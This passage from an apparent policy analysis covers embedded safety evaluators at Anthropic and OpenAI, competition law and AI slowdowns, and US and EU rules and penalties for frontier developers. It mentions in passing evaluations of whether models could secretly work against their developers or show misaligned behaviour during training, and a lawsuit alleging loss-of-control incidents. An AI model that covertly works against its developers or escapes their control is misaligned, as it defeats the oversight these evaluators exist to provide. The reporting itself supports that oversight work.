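On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had brought in six METR employees. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work with other companies could leak the design, though Clubic reports that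 Anthropic will generally try to share design details when there is a strong enough reason.

METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require the removal of narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can object in public without revealing what was removed. These terms are close to what Amodei promised, but only METR has them. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of an Anthropic risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish. Anthropic has also created an intermediate tier, in which evaluators can publish without approval but get less access than METR.

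#### What OpenAI allowed

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how to evaluate AI) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
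| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; staff interviews usable only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish the finding independently |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, and narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models used only internally |
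| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The evaluators are qualified and their work is useful, but an employee has much broader access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before they can have a substantive conversation, which an employee who wanted to report a skipped test might not want. Thezvi also points out that none of the four evaluators checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was Amodei's main reason for having evaluators.

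OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak has reason to be critical of his former employer, but he also knows how such access works because he had been its technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

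#### Too few people

Six people may be too few even with full access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six will spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Large banks, he points out, have whole teams of resident examiners. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. One investigator said the agents' results were often wrong or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the article draws on the investigators' own statements.

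A law that required embedded evaluators everywhere would make the shortage worse at first. If Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each needed a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, the five companies would need 30 people with rare skills. The companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would prevent testers from sharing staff between companies whose busy periods differ.

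### The competition-law obstacle

Frontier companies could in principle agree on a limit without a law, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models by three months, they would be withholding products from customers, much as a cartel does when it cuts output.

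Safety may be a poor defense against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association that forbade its members to compete on price argued that low bids led to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

Companies can usually cooperate more if they don't restrict what each sells. A common method for measuring perplexity would be easier to defend than an agreed maximum score. A company can also decide on its own to pause, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

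The simplest support would be a law requiring the limit, since companies would then not need an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt certain agreements. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they follow a government-approved voluntary agreement, and the government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An exemption for AI would need close supervision, or companies could use safety meetings to divide customers or fix prices.

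### What is binding so far

The widest agreement among American companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary, and a signatory that does nothing faces no legal penalty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. RBC-Ukraine reports that it provides for independent assessments but does not explain how to conduct them. The Accord may have had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cites it as a reason for its November agreements.

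Binding rules come from the European Union and American states. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe, with stricter duties for the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York's RAISE Act is closely similar. Illinois lawmakers have taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

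| Measure | Whom it covers | When it starts | Whether it reaches internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | September 2026, but not legally binding | OpenAI applies it to models in training and internal use |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers that put such models on the EU market | Duties from August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Mainly concerns models on the market |
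| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Yes, through frameworks and risk summaries sent to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 | Yes, through safety frameworks |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Frontier developers | Only if Congress passes it | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report more to the federal government about internal use than any other American measure. According to Fist and colleagues, each developer would have to explain publicly how it considers risk assessments before deploying a model internally. Developers would also have to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If the bill does not pass before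 the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of Congress that month, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on Amodei's essay.

These American measures mainly require companies to disclose what they do. They would not impose a 60-day wait or cap a model's perplexity, so a company can comply and still move as fast as its rivals. Thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Disclosure can still help, because it lets other companies and the public see who has cut a test.

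The penalties also vary widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026, Anthropic was on track to earn more than $40 billion a year, or $1 million about every 13 minutes. The EU can fine a general-purpose model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.2 billion at the same rate. Even that is less than the 5% extra income Quick earned in the milder version of the earlier example. But the EU can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which could cost far more.

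Companies can also face consequences in court. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The court has yet to test those claims. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with AI regulations. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so that a weak national rule would not replace stronger state ones.

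### The case against a common slowdown

President Trump has refused to slow American AI development. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) reported his promise in September, days after he had said the country would not be "putting on brakes". The strongest argument for his position is that China might catch up. Amodei shares this concern and says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, but he thinks they have time to take reasonable precautions if the government also tightens controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to data centers abroad.

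The speed limit would use up part of that lead. Under the formula for Anthropic's 14-day wait, a 90-day wait for a model that makes research 20% faster delays progress by 15 days. If the model doubles the speed of research, the delay is 45 days, or about a quarter of a six-month lead. The delays would add up with each model generation, so repeating them many times would require either Chinese cooperation or a larger lead.

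Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The pauses of 2026 partly support his view, but without a common rule nothing would stop a less careful company from going ahead. Amodei argues that one such company could endanger the public, and compares AI with aviation and medicines, where safety rules are compulsory.

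Others suspect the leading companies' motives. Chinese state media have accused them of seeking a monopoly. Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that companies with large legal departments would help write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

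Amodei's partial answer is to exempt smaller companies. A startup would face no extra cost until it approached the frontier, but would then have to meet standards that its larger rivals had helped to shape. Fist and colleagues want to avoid creating any regulator likely to concentrate power in a few companies. Published standards and a right to appeal would address some of Le Pogam's concern about officials, but would also slow decisions.

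Thezvi thinks Amodei's proposals are too weak. He supports risk reports but suspects that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic could satisfy any requirements with a document that looked good and changed little. He has the same worry about testing, because frontier companies already test their models and a test achieves little if a bad result has no consequence. Amodei's second and fifth principles would add a consequence by letting regulators block a model. How often they did so would depend on who set the thresholds and how high.
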